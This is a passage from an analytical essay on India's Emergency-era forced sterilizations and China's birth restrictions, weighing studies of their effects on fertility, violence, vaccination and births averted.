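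The new government dropped compulsion and renamed family planning "family welfare". Karan Singh, the former health minister, said family planning had become "a dirty word". Health ministry figures show how quickly the operations stopped and who had them when they resumed.

| Year | Sterilizations (millions) | Share that were vasectomies |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 3.1 | 84% |
| 1973–74 | 0.9 | 43% |
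| 1975–76 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 1976–77 | 8.3 | 75% |
| 1977–78 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 1980–81 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 1983–84 | 4.5 | 15% |

Women had also briefly made up most of those sterilized in 1973–74, after the government cut its budget and the big vasectomy camps closed. The Emergency made the shift to women permanent, because politicians had seen that angry men could turn against them at an election. Laparoscopy, which reached India at about the same time, also let surgeons perform tubal ligations quickly through a small cut, so camps could sterilize many women.

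In 1977 voters stopped the police from rounding up men for sterilization, but the government kept its targets until 1996, and health workers met them mainly by recruiting women. In a national survey in 2015–16, 36% of couples relied on female sterilization and 0.3% on male sterilization, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*. Three in eight men in the survey said contraception was women's business.

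### Births in the harshest districts

Singh and Vincent examined what happened afterwards in the districts where the campaign had been most severe. They scored each district by how sharply sterilization had increased:

coercion intensity = (share of couples sterilized in 1976–77 − share in 1975–76) / share in 1975–76

A district that went from 1% to 5% scores 4. The median score was 3.4, and they classed the districts above it as high-coercion.

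Singh and Vincent studied births using a 1986–87 survey of about 54,000 households. They compared couples in districts with more and less coercion who had the same number of children before the campaign. Couples who already had two or three children were the main targets, but those in high-coercion districts went on to have slightly more children than similar couples elsewhere, by between 0.1 and 0.2 per couple. Couples in high-coercion districts who had no children in 1976 went on to have about 0.1 fewer. Singh and Vincent found no evidence that coercion had reduced fertility on average. Pelras and Renk had already found that birth rates fell in every state between the early and late 1970s, by amounts unrelated to the number of sterilizations.

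The score is a sensible measure of sudden pressure but a poor measure of how many people could no longer have children. A district that went from 5% to 15% of couples sterilized scores only 2, lower than one that went from 1% to 5%, although surgeons there operated on a much larger share of couples. When Singh and Vincent used the share of couples sterilized in 1976–77 instead, the result reversed, and couples with children had fewer later births where sterilization was more widespread. This is consistent with the operations preventing births, although such districts may also have had more couples who wanted small families. So the sharpest increases in sterilization don't seem to have lowered fertility in the districts where they happened, but that doesn't mean the eight million operations prevented no births.

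### Why the effect was so small

Even a successful campaign would have been hard to detect. The American embassy's estimates from the 1960s imply that each sterilization prevented about 1.5 births. Surgeons performed about 5.5 million more operations in 1976–77 than in the year before, which gives

5,500,000 × 1.5 ≈ 8 million births averted

Spread over ten years, this is about 4% of India's roughly 21 million annual births. The true number was probably lower, for several reasons, some of which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than others.

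Some of the men already had all the children they were going to have. This was certainly common in the 1960s, when workers filled their quotas with older men. But the men who had vasectomies during the Emergency were about 35 on average, so many of their wives could still have become pregnant. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the couples had finished having children. Scott notes that, in the memories of the campaign that Emma Tarlo and others collected, people never mention whether they had wanted more children.

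Other couples would have chosen sterilization a year or two later anyway. In a 1978 survey cited by Sur, 19% of those sterilized said they had acted on their own initiative, while 72% named the influence of officials. Yearly totals also suggest that the campaign led some people to have the operation earlier than they otherwise would have. Over the next four years, surgeons performed about four million fewer operations than they would have at the 1975–76 rate, which would cancel most of the 5.5 million extra operations. But 1975–76 was an unusually busy year, and measured against the average for the previous decade, the shortfall was only about one million. The totals also don't show whether operations fell because people had already had them or because people now refused them, so this explanation remains untested.

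Singh and Vincent tested whether couples reacted by having more children. Among couples with two children, births increased most for those without a son, who may have hurried to have one in case the officials came back. Births in high-coercion districts also rose around 1982, after Gandhi's return to power. Singh and Vincent consider this limited evidence of a backlash, because the increase was modest and didn't appear under every method they tried.

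The emergency argument depends on the drastic measure working. In India, force led to an enormous number of sterilizations, but any reduction in births was too small to identify with confidence.

### Murder and rape

Singh and Vincent's main subject was violence. They assembled police records for 199 districts from 1972 to 2013 and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in high-coercion districts − change in low-coercion districts

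The subtraction removes the effects of permanent differences between the two groups, such as one always having been poorer, and of anything that affected the whole country equally. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign, which can't be checked directly. Murder and rape had followed similar trends in both groups before 1976, which gives that assumption some support, but the records cover only four of those years. High-coercion districts also had lower literacy, though allowing for this and similar differences left the murder result largely unchanged.

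After the campaign, high-coercion districts had about eight more murders and seven more reported rapes per million people each year than the comparison predicted. These are increases of 17% and 33% relative to the average over the whole period. The gap in murders lasted until 2006, and the gap in rapes lasted longer. Property crime did not rise in the same way, and it fell on the main measure.

The murder result is the more believable of the two, because police usually record a killing whether or not the victim's family reports it. Singh and Vincent acknowledge that the rape figures may partly reflect more women going to the police. The increase in reported rape was largest in states with more police per person, which was not true of murder. When they gave larger districts more weight, the increase in reported rape shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance.

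Singh and Vincent's argument from property crime is weaker. They reason that if high-coercion districts had simply become better at recording crime, thefts and burglaries would have risen too. But property crime did rise, by 20% or more, under two other measures of exposure to the campaign. They prefer their main measure because the alternatives may also reflect how active local government already was. That is a fair reason, but the contrast between violent crime and other crime still depends on the choice of measure.

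It is also unclear why a ten-month campaign would raise the murder rate for 30 years. Most people arrested for murder or rape after 1988 were under 50, and by the 1990s most of the sterilized men were older than that. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliation and threatened masculinity changed how men treated women, and that boys learned from them. In a 1998–99 survey, women in high-coercion districts were more likely to need permission to go to the market and to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. These differences mostly disappeared when Singh and Vincent compared districts within the same state, so they may reflect older differences between north and south. A later survey found that older men in high-coercion districts were somewhat less satisfied with their lives, even within states, but no more likely to be depressed. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody has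 traced the violence to the operations themselves.

### Vaccination and trust in medicine

Health workers who had recruited men for vasectomies also ran clinics for children. Pelras and Renk used a 1982 survey of rural families to see whether parents began to avoid them. They compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same village, across states that had exceeded their sterilization targets by different amounts.

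Pelras and Renk found in their 2022 working paper that the chance of a child receiving any vaccine, which averaged 75%, fell 14 percentage points more in a state that doubled its sterilization target than in one that only met it. For the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, the difference was about seven points, on an average of only 20%. In the published version, from 2023, they measured sterilization by district and again found a substantial fall in vaccination.

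The first figure may be too high. India had its last smallpox case in 1975 and then stopped smallpox vaccination, so younger children everywhere had one fewer way to be counted as having received "any vaccine". If the high-coercion states had depended more on smallpox vaccination, their rates would have fallen further than other states' rates even without the Emergency. The estimate for the triple vaccine avoids this problem but is less certain, especially in the comparison between siblings.

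Pelras and Renk think parents lost trust in medicine. They had no direct measure of trust, so they ruled out other explanations. Health staff and clinics had not grown more slowly overall in high-coercion states. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, so they had not become careless about their children's health. The drop was larger among literate parents, who were more likely to have read about the abuses, and among families near a rural hospital. This evidence is persuasive that distrust was at least part of the cause. However, Singh and Vincent found no rise in child deaths in high-coercion districts.

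Some of the distrust may have lasted. During a polio outbreak in northern India in 2002, parents refused the vaccine because of a rumour that the drops would sterilize their children. Economists are still puzzled that most Indian households pay private practitioners, many without medical qualifications, even where public hospitals offer qualified doctors for free. Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, links this to the campaign, though poor service in public hospitals is an obvious rival explanation.

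### Whether family planning recovered

Critics often say the Emergency set voluntary family planning back by a generation, and Outlook India asks whether the programme ever recovered. In 1977, Gulhati more cautiously called the Emergency a major setback and expected new initiatives to take some time.

Gulhati was closer. By official estimates, the share of couples using contraception rose from 17% to nearly 24% during the campaign. It fell to about 22% by 1980, passed its earlier peak in 1982, and reached 44% by 1991. The birth rate, which had been falling, stayed at 33 or 34 per thousand from 1977 to 1984. But the total fertility rate fell from about 5.2 in 1971 to 4.5 in 1981 and 3.6 in 1991, and it is now below replacement. This looks like a delay of five or six years, and it may have been shorter, because the birth rate also depends on the number of young women.

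The recovery was less voluntary than these figures suggest, because the government still relied on targets and payments. In 1998–99, women in the high-coercion districts were still about four to six percentage points less likely to have been sterilized than women elsewhere. The critics are right about men. Almost no men now accept vasectomy, the safer operation, although millions did before 1975, many of them for the money.

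## How China came to adopt and enforce the one-child policy

When Indian voters voted Indira Gandhi out of office in March 1977, Chinese officials had already been forcing women to limit their births for several years. At that time they allowed most couples two or three children. The one-child policy lowered the limit in 1980, but the same officials enforced it with many of the same methods.

### "Later, longer, fewer"

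Mao Zedong sometimes said that a socialist country had nothing to fear from a large population. But in 1957 he complained that China had plans for producing cloth, tables and steel and "no plan for producing humans". In 1971 his government set out to cut population growth from 2.5% a year to 1% in the cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975.

The campaign's slogan was "later, longer, fewer". Women were to marry no earlier than 25 in the cities and 23 in the countryside, and men two or three years later. Couples were to leave at least three or four years between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

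*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that this campaign was coercive, though many accounts treat it as voluntary. Officials in villages and workplaces kept records of women's births, contraception and menstrual periods to catch unauthorized pregnancies early. Some factories had quotas for births as well as for goods, and a woman without an allotment was not supposed to become pregnant even if she had fewer than two children. If she did, officials harassed her and her husband until they agreed to an abortion. Officials also threatened to leave the baby off the household register, which would deny the child ration coupons and schooling.

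The total fertility rate fell from about six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. In the cities it was only about 1.5 by 1978. Economists disagree about how much of the fall the campaign caused, but its size weakened the case for harsher measures. The leaders' best remaining argument was that the baby boom generation of the 1960s was about to start families. China had more than 25 million births in most years from 1962 to 1970.

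### Song Jian's model

Song Jian was a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, who worked in a missile laboratory. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) explains that he came to work on population because sociology and demography had barely existed in China since Mao's purges, while most defence scientists had kept working.

Song got the idea for his model in the Netherlands. Waning reports in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* that Song visited Twente University of Technology in 1975, where the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder took him for a beer and described his group's work on population. Song was immediately interested. Other accounts say Song discovered such models in 1978, when he and Olsder met again at a conference in Helsinki. The Club of Rome had inspired the Dutch group's work. It had sponsored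 *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study whose computer model showed population and industry growing until resources ran short and both collapsed.

In *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, Olsder and Strijbos (1975) asked how to shrink a population to a chosen size as quickly as possible by controlling births. With no other conditions, the country would simply cut births at once to the level that would maintain the smaller population, then wait one lifetime. But this could leave too few workers to support everyone else, so they required workers to make up at least a fixed share of the population throughout. In one deliberately unrealistic example, where the share was a third, births halved immediately, halved again after half a lifetime, and halved once more after a whole one. They wrote that the paper was not concerned with the social and political problems of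 running such a programme.

Song applied this kind of mathematics to China. In simplified form, his model had two equations:

P(a + 1, t + 1) = P(a, t) × s(a)

births in year t = β × Σ W(a, t) × h(a)

Here P(a, t) is the number of people aged a in year t, and s(a) is the share of them who survive the year. W(a, t) is the number of women of that age, h(a) is the share of childbearing that happens at that age, and β is the total fertility rate. The first equation ages everyone by a year and removes those who die, and the second adds newborns. A computer repeats the calculation for each year up to 2080.

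A user of the model can pick a value of β and calculate how large the population becomes, or pick a final population and solve for the β that leads to it. Song's group decided that China should have 700 million people or fewer in 2080, compared with about a billion at the time. To reach that target, women would need to average closer to one child than two. Von Foerster, another engineer, had called for this sort of control in 1960 with his "peoplo-stat".

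In 1979 Song and his colleague Li Guangyuan presented six projections at a conference in Chengdu. The most alarming assumed that women would go on having three children each, and gave a population of more than 4.2 billion in 2080. A rough check gives a similar answer. With replacement fertility at 2.1, each generation would be 3 / 2.1 ≈ 1.43 times as large as the one before. A century contains about 3.7 generations, so

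980 million × 1.43^3.7 ≈ 3.7 billion

and China's large number of young people would push the total higher.

The arithmetic behind the projection of 4.2 billion was sound, but the result was alarming because it assumed that women would have three children each for a century. They were already having fewer than three on average, and the fertility rate had halved in a decade. The critic Yi Fuxian, writing in the Taipei Times (2023), thinks the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without any official limits.

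The target of 700 million was a judgement too, since the number of people China could support in 2080 depended on future crop yields and living standards. Even the starting figures were doubtful, because China had not held a census since 1964. *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (White, 2016) calls the data behind the scientists' calculations faulty and inadequate.

Song treated β as a setting that the government could adjust. His equations left out what couples wanted, so they could not show that couples might come to want fewer children, or that they might hide a birth or flee their village to give birth. The equations also made no distinction between sons and daughters. In the countryside, a son worked his parents' land and supported them in old age, while a daughter usually married into another village and had to put her husband's family first. A couple whose only child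 was a girl therefore faced a poor and lonely old age, and some parents would do terrible things to avoid it.

Ageing was a different kind of omission, because the model tracked every age group and could easily have shown it. The Dutch mathematicians had built their problem around ageing. China's leaders told the public in 1980 that ageing would not become a problem for at least 40 years. They were roughly right about the date, but if they were choosing a population size for 2080, they should have considered a problem they expected by 2020.

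### Engineers or party leaders

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done the most to establish Song's importance. Drawing on years of conversations with Chinese insiders, she argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song arbitrarily adapted the Club of Rome's work and persuaded China's leaders that a one-child limit was the only way out. In her account, the leaders trusted him because he was a defence scientist, a group with enormous prestige, and because his numbers looked like hard science.

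Other evidence supports much of this. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) agrees that Song's computer projections overwhelmed the cautious, mostly verbal arguments of the social scientists at Chengdu. On 7 March 1980 the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published an article on population targets written by Song, Li, the economist Tian Xueyuan and a fourth colleague. Tian later recalled attending the party's meetings on population that year and drafting the report to its Secretariat, so a member of Song's team helped write the advice the leaders received. *Song Jian* (2011), published by the state newspaper *China Daily*, also credits Song with helping to shape the policy.

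Whyte, Wang and Cai think the leaders had mostly made up their minds before Song produced his projections. They were considering a one-child limit in 1978, and some local governments were by then rewarding couples who stopped at one child and punishing those who had three. Sterilizations across the country more than doubled between 1978 and 1979. On this view, Song gave a scientific-sounding justification for a policy the leaders wanted for economic reasons. In *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, Whyte (2015) adds that Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues saw China falling behind its neighbours. They hoped that higher living standards would repair the party's reputation after the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the violence of the Cultural Revolution.

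The economic motive is well documented. Deng's government wanted output per person to reach $1,000 by 2000, a target it later reduced to $800, and scientists told it that this required a population of at most 1.2 billion. In a document reprinted in Beijing Review (2011), the party defended the same ceiling by warning of shortages of food, housing, schooling and jobs.

But the ceiling mattered less than the leaders thought. If China produced the same amount with 1.3 billion people, output per person would be

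1.2 / 1.3 ≈ 92%

of the target. This is a loss of 8%, less than one good year's growth in the boom that followed, and it assumes that the extra 100 million people would produce nothing. China had nearly 1.27 billion people in 2000 and beat its economic goal anyway.

The leaders could also have met their population target with a milder policy. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated that a two-child limit, combined with later marriage and longer gaps between births, would have kept the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. So economic aims explain why the leaders wanted fewer births, but not why they insisted on one child instead of two. Song's target for 2080, however, did require close to one child per couple. He probably did more to defeat the two-child alternative than to put the one-child limit on the agenda, but Whyte, Wang and Cai acknowledge that the record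 of how the leaders decided is still unclear. Olsder believes the policy would have come without his conversation with Song, perhaps at a different time or in a slightly different form.

In February 1980 a *People's Daily* editorial called one child per couple the "only and best way" to soften the coming peak in births. On 25 September the party's Central Committee published an open letter asking members of the party and its youth league to have only one child. This was the emergency argument again, but its third premise was unusual because the measures that the leaders thought too weak were already coercive and had coincided with one of the fastest falls in fertility ever recorded.

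### Permits, penalties and operations

Couples now needed a state permit to have a child legally. In the cities, women had monthly or quarterly gynaecological examinations, and officials pressed any woman who was pregnant without a permit to have an abortion immediately. Parents who broke the rules could be fined or lose their job, their housing or even their right to live in the city. Those who stopped at one child got free healthcare and priority in school admissions.

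Officials found the policy harder to enforce in the countryside, where Deng's reforms were returning farming to individual households and weakening officials' control over villagers' incomes. They often relied on short campaigns, in which teams of medical staff and party workers arrived without warning to end unauthorized pregnancies and sterilize people who had exceeded the limit. White describes officials wrecking new houses, detaining a pregnant woman's parents or grandparents until she gave in, and forcing women onto trucks that took them to surgery. Each level of government handed quotas down to the next, as in India, and missing one could ruin an official's promising career.

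The health ministry's yearly counts, in millions, show the scale:

| Year | Abortions | Sterilizations | IUD insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 1973 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| 1979 | 7.9 | 5.3 | About twice the 1971 figure |
| 1983 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 17.8 |

The 1983 figures reflect a sterilization drive that the government launched in late 1982 to eliminate third and later births. China sterilized about two and a half times as many people in 1983 as India had in 1976–77, and about one and a half times as many as a share of its population. Most of the operations were tubal ligations. As in India, officials filled their quotas partly with people who were unlikely to have more children, including many women who were already using contraception reliably. The UN gave its award to Qian Xinzhong, the minister responsible, in the same year.

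The counts don't separate forced operations from voluntary ones, or early abortions from late ones. The anthropologist Steven Mosher, who lived in a village in Guangdong in 1979 and 1980, saw officials confine dozens of pregnant women for days or weeks and harangue them until they agreed to abortions. He also documented abortions by Caesarean section in the last three months of pregnancy. Such cases continued for decades. In 2012 officials forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion by injection when she was seven months pregnant, and a photograph of her lying in hospital beside her stillborn daughter spread across the Chinese internet.

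Despite this force, the total fertility rate was higher in 1990 than in 1980. One reason was a government oversight. A 1980 marriage law set minimum ages of 20 for women and 22 for men, well below those that officials had enforced in the 1970s. People began marrying about two years younger, so they had children sooner.

### A second chance to have a son

Villagers bribed officials for permits, hid until a campaign ended, and sometimes attacked or killed family planning workers. Some parents killed or abandoned newborn girls. In 1984 the central government made a concession on the issue that mattered most to farmers. Its Document No. 7 led most provinces to let rural couples whose first child was a girl have a second, usually after a wait of several years. The government described this as opening a small hole to close a large one.

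The change made the policy less cruel to families without a son, but it also made official the idea that a daughter was not enough. Sex selection continued. Ultrasound let parents learn the sex of a fetus, and by the 2010 census about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal ratio of about 105.

There were other exceptions. Ethnic minorities never had to stop at one child, and couples in which both partners were only children could generally have two. But Jiangsu and Sichuan, two very populous provinces, kept the one-child limit for almost everyone. If all couples had obeyed their local rules in the late 1990s, nearly two-thirds of the population would have had one child.

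Many village officials disliked the limit as much as their neighbours did, and after 1984 they often ignored births or reported false numbers. The government tightened control again after it crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. From 1991, an official who missed the birth target could be refused promotion even if the local economy had done well. Fines rose sharply around the same time. In 1995 the family planning authorities banned seven practices, including beating offenders, destroying their houses or crops, and punishing their relatives and neighbours. These were largely things officials had been doing, and some continued to do them after the ban.

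### From limiting births to encouraging them

The leaders had said in 1980 that a different policy might be possible after 30 years. Surveys that put the total fertility rate at 1.65 in 1991 and 1.52 in 1992 were a reason to change it much sooner. Most experts did not believe the figures, because they knew that parents hid unauthorized children. Coercion had given parents and officials a reason to falsify the statistics that could have persuaded the government to end it. For years the government used an estimate of about 1.8 and warned that births could rebound. In 2004 the demographer Zhigang Guo argued that the rate had fallen below 1.5 by the late 1990s, and estimates based on the 2020 census later supported him. Guo, Yi and Zhang conclude that the overestimate delayed reform by more than ten years.

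Another bad forecast then slowed the reform. A team led by the demographer Zhenwu Zhai estimated that if every couple could have two children from 2012, births would peak at almost 50 million a year. The government began cautiously in 2013 by allowing a second child to couples in which one partner was an only child. In October 2015 it announced that all couples could have two children from 2016. Births rose from 16.5 million in 2015 to about 18 million in each of the next two years, and then fell steeply.

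The government raised the limit to three children in 2021 and abolished the fines. It now pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three, and by July 2026 it had paid that year's subsidy for 25.16 million children, according to People's Daily's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026). It also waives fees for the last year of kindergarten. Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) says this has benefited about 24 million children.

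These measures have not raised births so far. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) reports that births fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 7.92 million in 2025, with a brief recovery in 2024. Deaths in 2025 reached 11.31 million. Yi's *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (2026) reports that when the one-child policy ended, officials expected 14.33 million births in 2025. The total fertility rate was about 1.0 in 2023 and is probably lower now, as there were 12% fewer births in 2025 than in 2023. Guo, Yi and Zhang blame the cost of raising children, the damage that motherhood does to women's careers, and a habit of having small families that the one-child policy helped create. They think the subsidies are far too small.

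At 2023 birth and death rates, China's population would fall to about 400 million some time after 2083, according to *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* (Zhang, 2025). That is far below the 700 million that Song's group wanted. But the projection assumes that birth rates will stay the same for 60 years, and Song's figure of 4.2 billion shows how unreliable that assumption can be.

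## How many births China's restrictions prevented

In May 2006 Zhang Weiqing, the minister in charge of China's birth limits, wrote in a Communist Party journal that the restrictions had prevented 400 million births by the end of 2005, not counting births prevented by economic development. Chinese officials have often repeated the 400 million figure since, usually crediting it to the one-child policy. Prevented births can't be counted directly, so researchers compare the births that occurred with a counterfactual, an estimate of how many would have occurred without the policy. Researchers who choose different counterfactuals get answers hundreds of millions apart.

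### Where 400 million came from

In *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (2018), Wang, Cai and colleagues traced the figure to a study that the government's family planning commission had sponsored in the late 1990s. The researchers used the crude birth rate, the number of births per thousand people in a year. They drew a straight line through China's rate between 1950 and 1970, when it fell slightly, and extended the line to 1998. The line reached 28.4 per thousand that year, while the real rate was 15.6. The researchers added up the gaps since 1970 and got 338 million births averted.

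The line was a poor guide. China's birth rate had dropped from 34 in 1957 to 18 during the famine in 1961 and then jumped to 43 in 1963, so there was no steady trend to extend. Birth rates also fell in many other countries after 1970. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai looked at 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, whose birth rates in 1970 were close to China's and whose governments did not make birth control compulsory. Their average rate fell to 22.0 by 1998. The gap for that year is therefore

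with the official line: 28.4 − 15.6 = 12.8 births per thousand people

with the 16 countries: 22.0 − 15.6 = 6.4 births per thousand people

Changing the counterfactual halves the number of births averted in 1998.

Whyte, Wang and Cai also accuse officials of inflating 338 million to 400 million. This seems unfair, since seven more years at a gap of 12.8 births per thousand people would have added about 110 million. Changing the start date was much worse. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a vice-minister kept the 400 million figure but counted from 1980 instead of 1970, which credited the one-child policy with the births prevented by the "later, longer, fewer" campaign. An estimate made in 1980 was that 56 million births had been averted in the 1970s. The commission had a motive to exaggerate, because most of China's leading demographers had proposed phasing out the one-child policy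 in 2004.

### How a small gap becomes a large total

A woman's childbearing years last from about 15 to 49, or 35 years. A gap in the total fertility rate can be spread over those years:

births averted in a year = women aged 15 to 49 × fertility gap / 35

Suppose a country has 200 million women of childbearing age, and each would have 0.7 more children over her life without the policy. Then

0.7 / 35 = 0.02 births per woman per year

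200 million × 0.02 = 4 million births averted per year

and if the policy lasts 35 years, as the one-child policy roughly did, the total is 140 million.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. China had about 300 million women of childbearing age by 1990, and using that number raises the estimate to 210 million prevented births. Cutting the gap from 0.7 to 0.5 then lowers it to 150 million. Nobody can measure the gap directly, and reasonable people could easily disagree about it by 0.2.

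The example also leaves out descendants. About half of the 4 million children averted each year would have been girls, and some of them would have become mothers before the 35 years were over. If they had two children each at the age of 25, the girls from the first ten years would have added

2 million × 2 × 10 = 40 million

which brings the original total to 180 million. Descendants belong in an estimate of how much smaller China's population is today. They don't belong in a count of how many pregnancies officials prevented, and the two numbers move further apart every year.

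The choice of counterfactual makes the most difference. These estimates all cover roughly 1970 to 1990:

| What would have happened without the limits | Births averted |
|---|---|
| Fertility falls as in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan | 110 million |
| Fertility falls as in Vietnam | 155 million |
| Not stated (a figure from the head of the family planning commission) | 200 million |
| Fertility stays at 5.8 births per woman | 400 million |

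Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan were far richer and more urban than China, so the first estimate is probably too low. The last estimate is certainly too high, because it assumes that Chinese couples would have kept having nearly six children for 20 years while families almost everywhere else in Asia got smaller.

### Before and after 1980

Up to three-quarters of the decline in China's fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy, according to Whyte, Wang and Cai. The total fertility rate fell by about three births per woman in the 1970s and by a little over one afterwards.

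The government didn't cause all of the 1970s decline either. Guo and colleagues review two estimates of the effect of "later, longer, fewer". One compared provinces that set up offices to enforce the campaign at different times, and attributed about half of the decade's decline to it. The other, from 2026, estimated the effect at 0.95 births per woman, or about 30% of the decline. Child deaths had also almost halved between 1950 and 1970, which tends to lower births.

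The timing of the decline is good evidence that the one-child policy didn't cause all of it, but it doesn't prove that the policy did little. A limit can also prevent births by keeping fertility from rising again, and the one-child policy was in force for three and a half decades, compared with one for the 1970s campaign.

### Goodkind's comparison countries

The demographer Daniel Goodkind thought his colleagues had dismissed the official figure without offering a better one. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China’s Birth Restrictions*, started with China's population in 1970 and projected it forward using other countries' fertility rates. His results, in millions, include descendants:

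| Fertility follows | Fewer people by 2015 | Fewer people by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 360 | 705 |
| The 16 countries | 520 | 945 |
| India | 940 | 2,095 |

He considered the first two rows the most defensible and treated the comparison with India as an upper limit, because its people had less schooling than China's. For the opposite reason, he thought Amartya Sen's comparison with the well-educated Indian state of Kerala understated the effect. His critics had picked the 16 countries to show that the official figure was exaggerated.

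Goodkind preferred Vietnam as a single comparison. Like China, it has a Confucian heritage and went through a communist revolution followed by market reforms. But Vietnam adopted a two-child policy in the late 1980s. Couples who broke it typically lost two to seven months' income, compared with two to seven years' income in China. So 360 million is partly an estimate of how many more births harsh limits prevented than milder ones would have.

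Wang and colleagues objected that Vietnam was much poorer than China. By 2015 China's income per person was more than three times Vietnam's, and 56% of its people lived in cities, compared with 34% in Vietnam. Richer and more urban countries usually have fewer births, so some of the gap that Goodkind attributed to policy may be due to development. Wang and colleagues thought Thailand was a better match. Its fertility closely followed China's after the mid-1980s, and its government never forced anyone to stop having children.

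Goodkind reasonably answered that very low fertility arrived in China two or three decades too soon for development to explain it. When China's total fertility rate fell to 1.5, its income per person was about $2,900, less than a third of Thailand's when it reached the same rate. Taiwan's was above $27,000. Wang and colleagues replied that countries had reached 1.5 at incomes anywhere from $3,000 to $38,000, so no income threshold exists. But the $3,000 is China's own figure, and they can't use the case in dispute to show that such cases are normal. They argue more convincingly that Chinese women in the 1970s were unusually healthy and well educated for such a poor country, which income figures don't measure.

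### The disputed rebound

Goodkind also claimed that the one-child policy by itself had reduced the population by about 400 million by 2015. Using the 16 countries, he put the total reduction since 1970 at 520 million. He subtracted 122 million, his estimate for the children averted in the 1970s and their descendants, and attributed the remaining 397 million to the one-child policy.

Wang and colleagues reran his projection and found what this implied. The 16 countries averaged 4.6 births per woman in 1980. Crediting the one-child policy with the entire gap after that date amounts to assuming that, without it, China's rate would have leapt from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. They called this absurd and recalculated the policy's effect with smaller jumps. Their results for 2015, in millions, were:

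| Assumed fertility rate in 1980 | Then falling as in the 16 countries | Then falling as in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 173 | 130 |
| 3.5 | 239 | 181 |
| 4.0 | 305 | 233 |
| 4.6 (4.13 for Vietnam) | 379 | 245 |

Goodkind's article mentioned only a rebound "above three births per family", which fits the first two rows best. He told a reporter for *Science* that he had assumed 4.0. Even that would be an extraordinary jump. Hvistendahl (2017) noted in *Analysis of China’s one-child policy sparks uproar* that the fertility rate rose by less than half a birth in a year at the start of the American baby boom.

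Goodkind replied to his critics in *If Science Had Come First* (2018) and later summarized his case for a rebound in fertility. He argued that women who had been forced to postpone children in the 1970s would have wanted them in the 1980s. He also pointed out that the end of collective farming had weakened enforcement and left parents more dependent on their children in old age, and that the government had let people marry younger. He took the figure of 4.0 from Taiwan, where fertility had fallen in ten years from 5.8, China's level in 1970, to 4.0.

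Some rebound seems likely, since fertility did not fall in the 1980s even with the one-child policy in force. But Taiwan's rate passed through 4.0 while falling, so it is not a precedent for a rise from 2.8. The argument about marriage is also weak, because officials relaxed the rules on late marriage partly because they thought a one-child limit made them unnecessary. Without the limit, officials would probably have kept those rules.

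The county of Yicheng, in Shanxi province, offers a more direct test. From the 1980s it let couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Critics of the one-child policy cited the county's low birth rate as proof that a two-child limit would have been safe. Goodkind replied that officials there also used considerable coercion, and that the county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s. Wang and colleagues distrust the older figures because they show no dip during the great famine. Either way, Yicheng's fertility under a two-child limit was far below four births per woman.

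### A synthetic China

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, tried to avoid choosing comparison countries by hand. They used the synthetic control method, in which a computer builds an imaginary country from a weighted mix of real ones:

synthetic fertility = w₁ × fertility in country 1 + w₂ × fertility in country 2 + …

None of the weights can be negative, and they must add up to 1. The computer picks the weights that make the mix resemble the real country as closely as possible over the period before the policy begins. The weights then stay fixed, and any later gap between the real country and the mix is the policy's estimated effect.

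Suppose China had 5.85 births per woman before a policy, country A had 6.5 and country B had 5.2. The average of A and B is also 5.85. If the rates later fall to 6.0 in A, 4.0 in B and 3.5 in China, the average of A and B is 5.0, and the policy's estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5 births per woman.

Gietel-Basten and colleagues had 63 countries to draw on. They matched income, schooling, life expectancy, the average age of mothers and the ratio of boys to girls, as well as fertility. They did this twice, once for the 1973 policy and once for the 1979 policy:

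| | "Later, longer, fewer" (1973) | One-child policy (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| Main countries in the mix | India 37%, Jordan 21%, Thailand 15%, Ireland 10% | South Korea 75%, Thailand 16%, India 4% |
| Estimated effect on population | 85 million fewer people by the end of the 1970s | 70 million more people by 2015 |
| Larger than chance would explain? | Yes | No |

The test for chance treated other countries as if they had adopted China's policies in the same years. If countries without such policies often show gaps as large as China's, China's gap is weak evidence of an effect. China's gap after 1973 was clearly larger than nearly all of theirs, but its gap after 1979 was not, so the 70 million figure is weak evidence that the one-child policy increased the population.

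Goodkind (2019) published his objections alongside the study in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*. He pointed out that the study had excluded 123 countries because of missing data, and that their fertility averaged 4.7 births per woman, compared with 3.6 in the countries that remained. Gietel-Basten and colleagues had partly dealt with this by repeating the analysis with up to 123 countries and got similar results.

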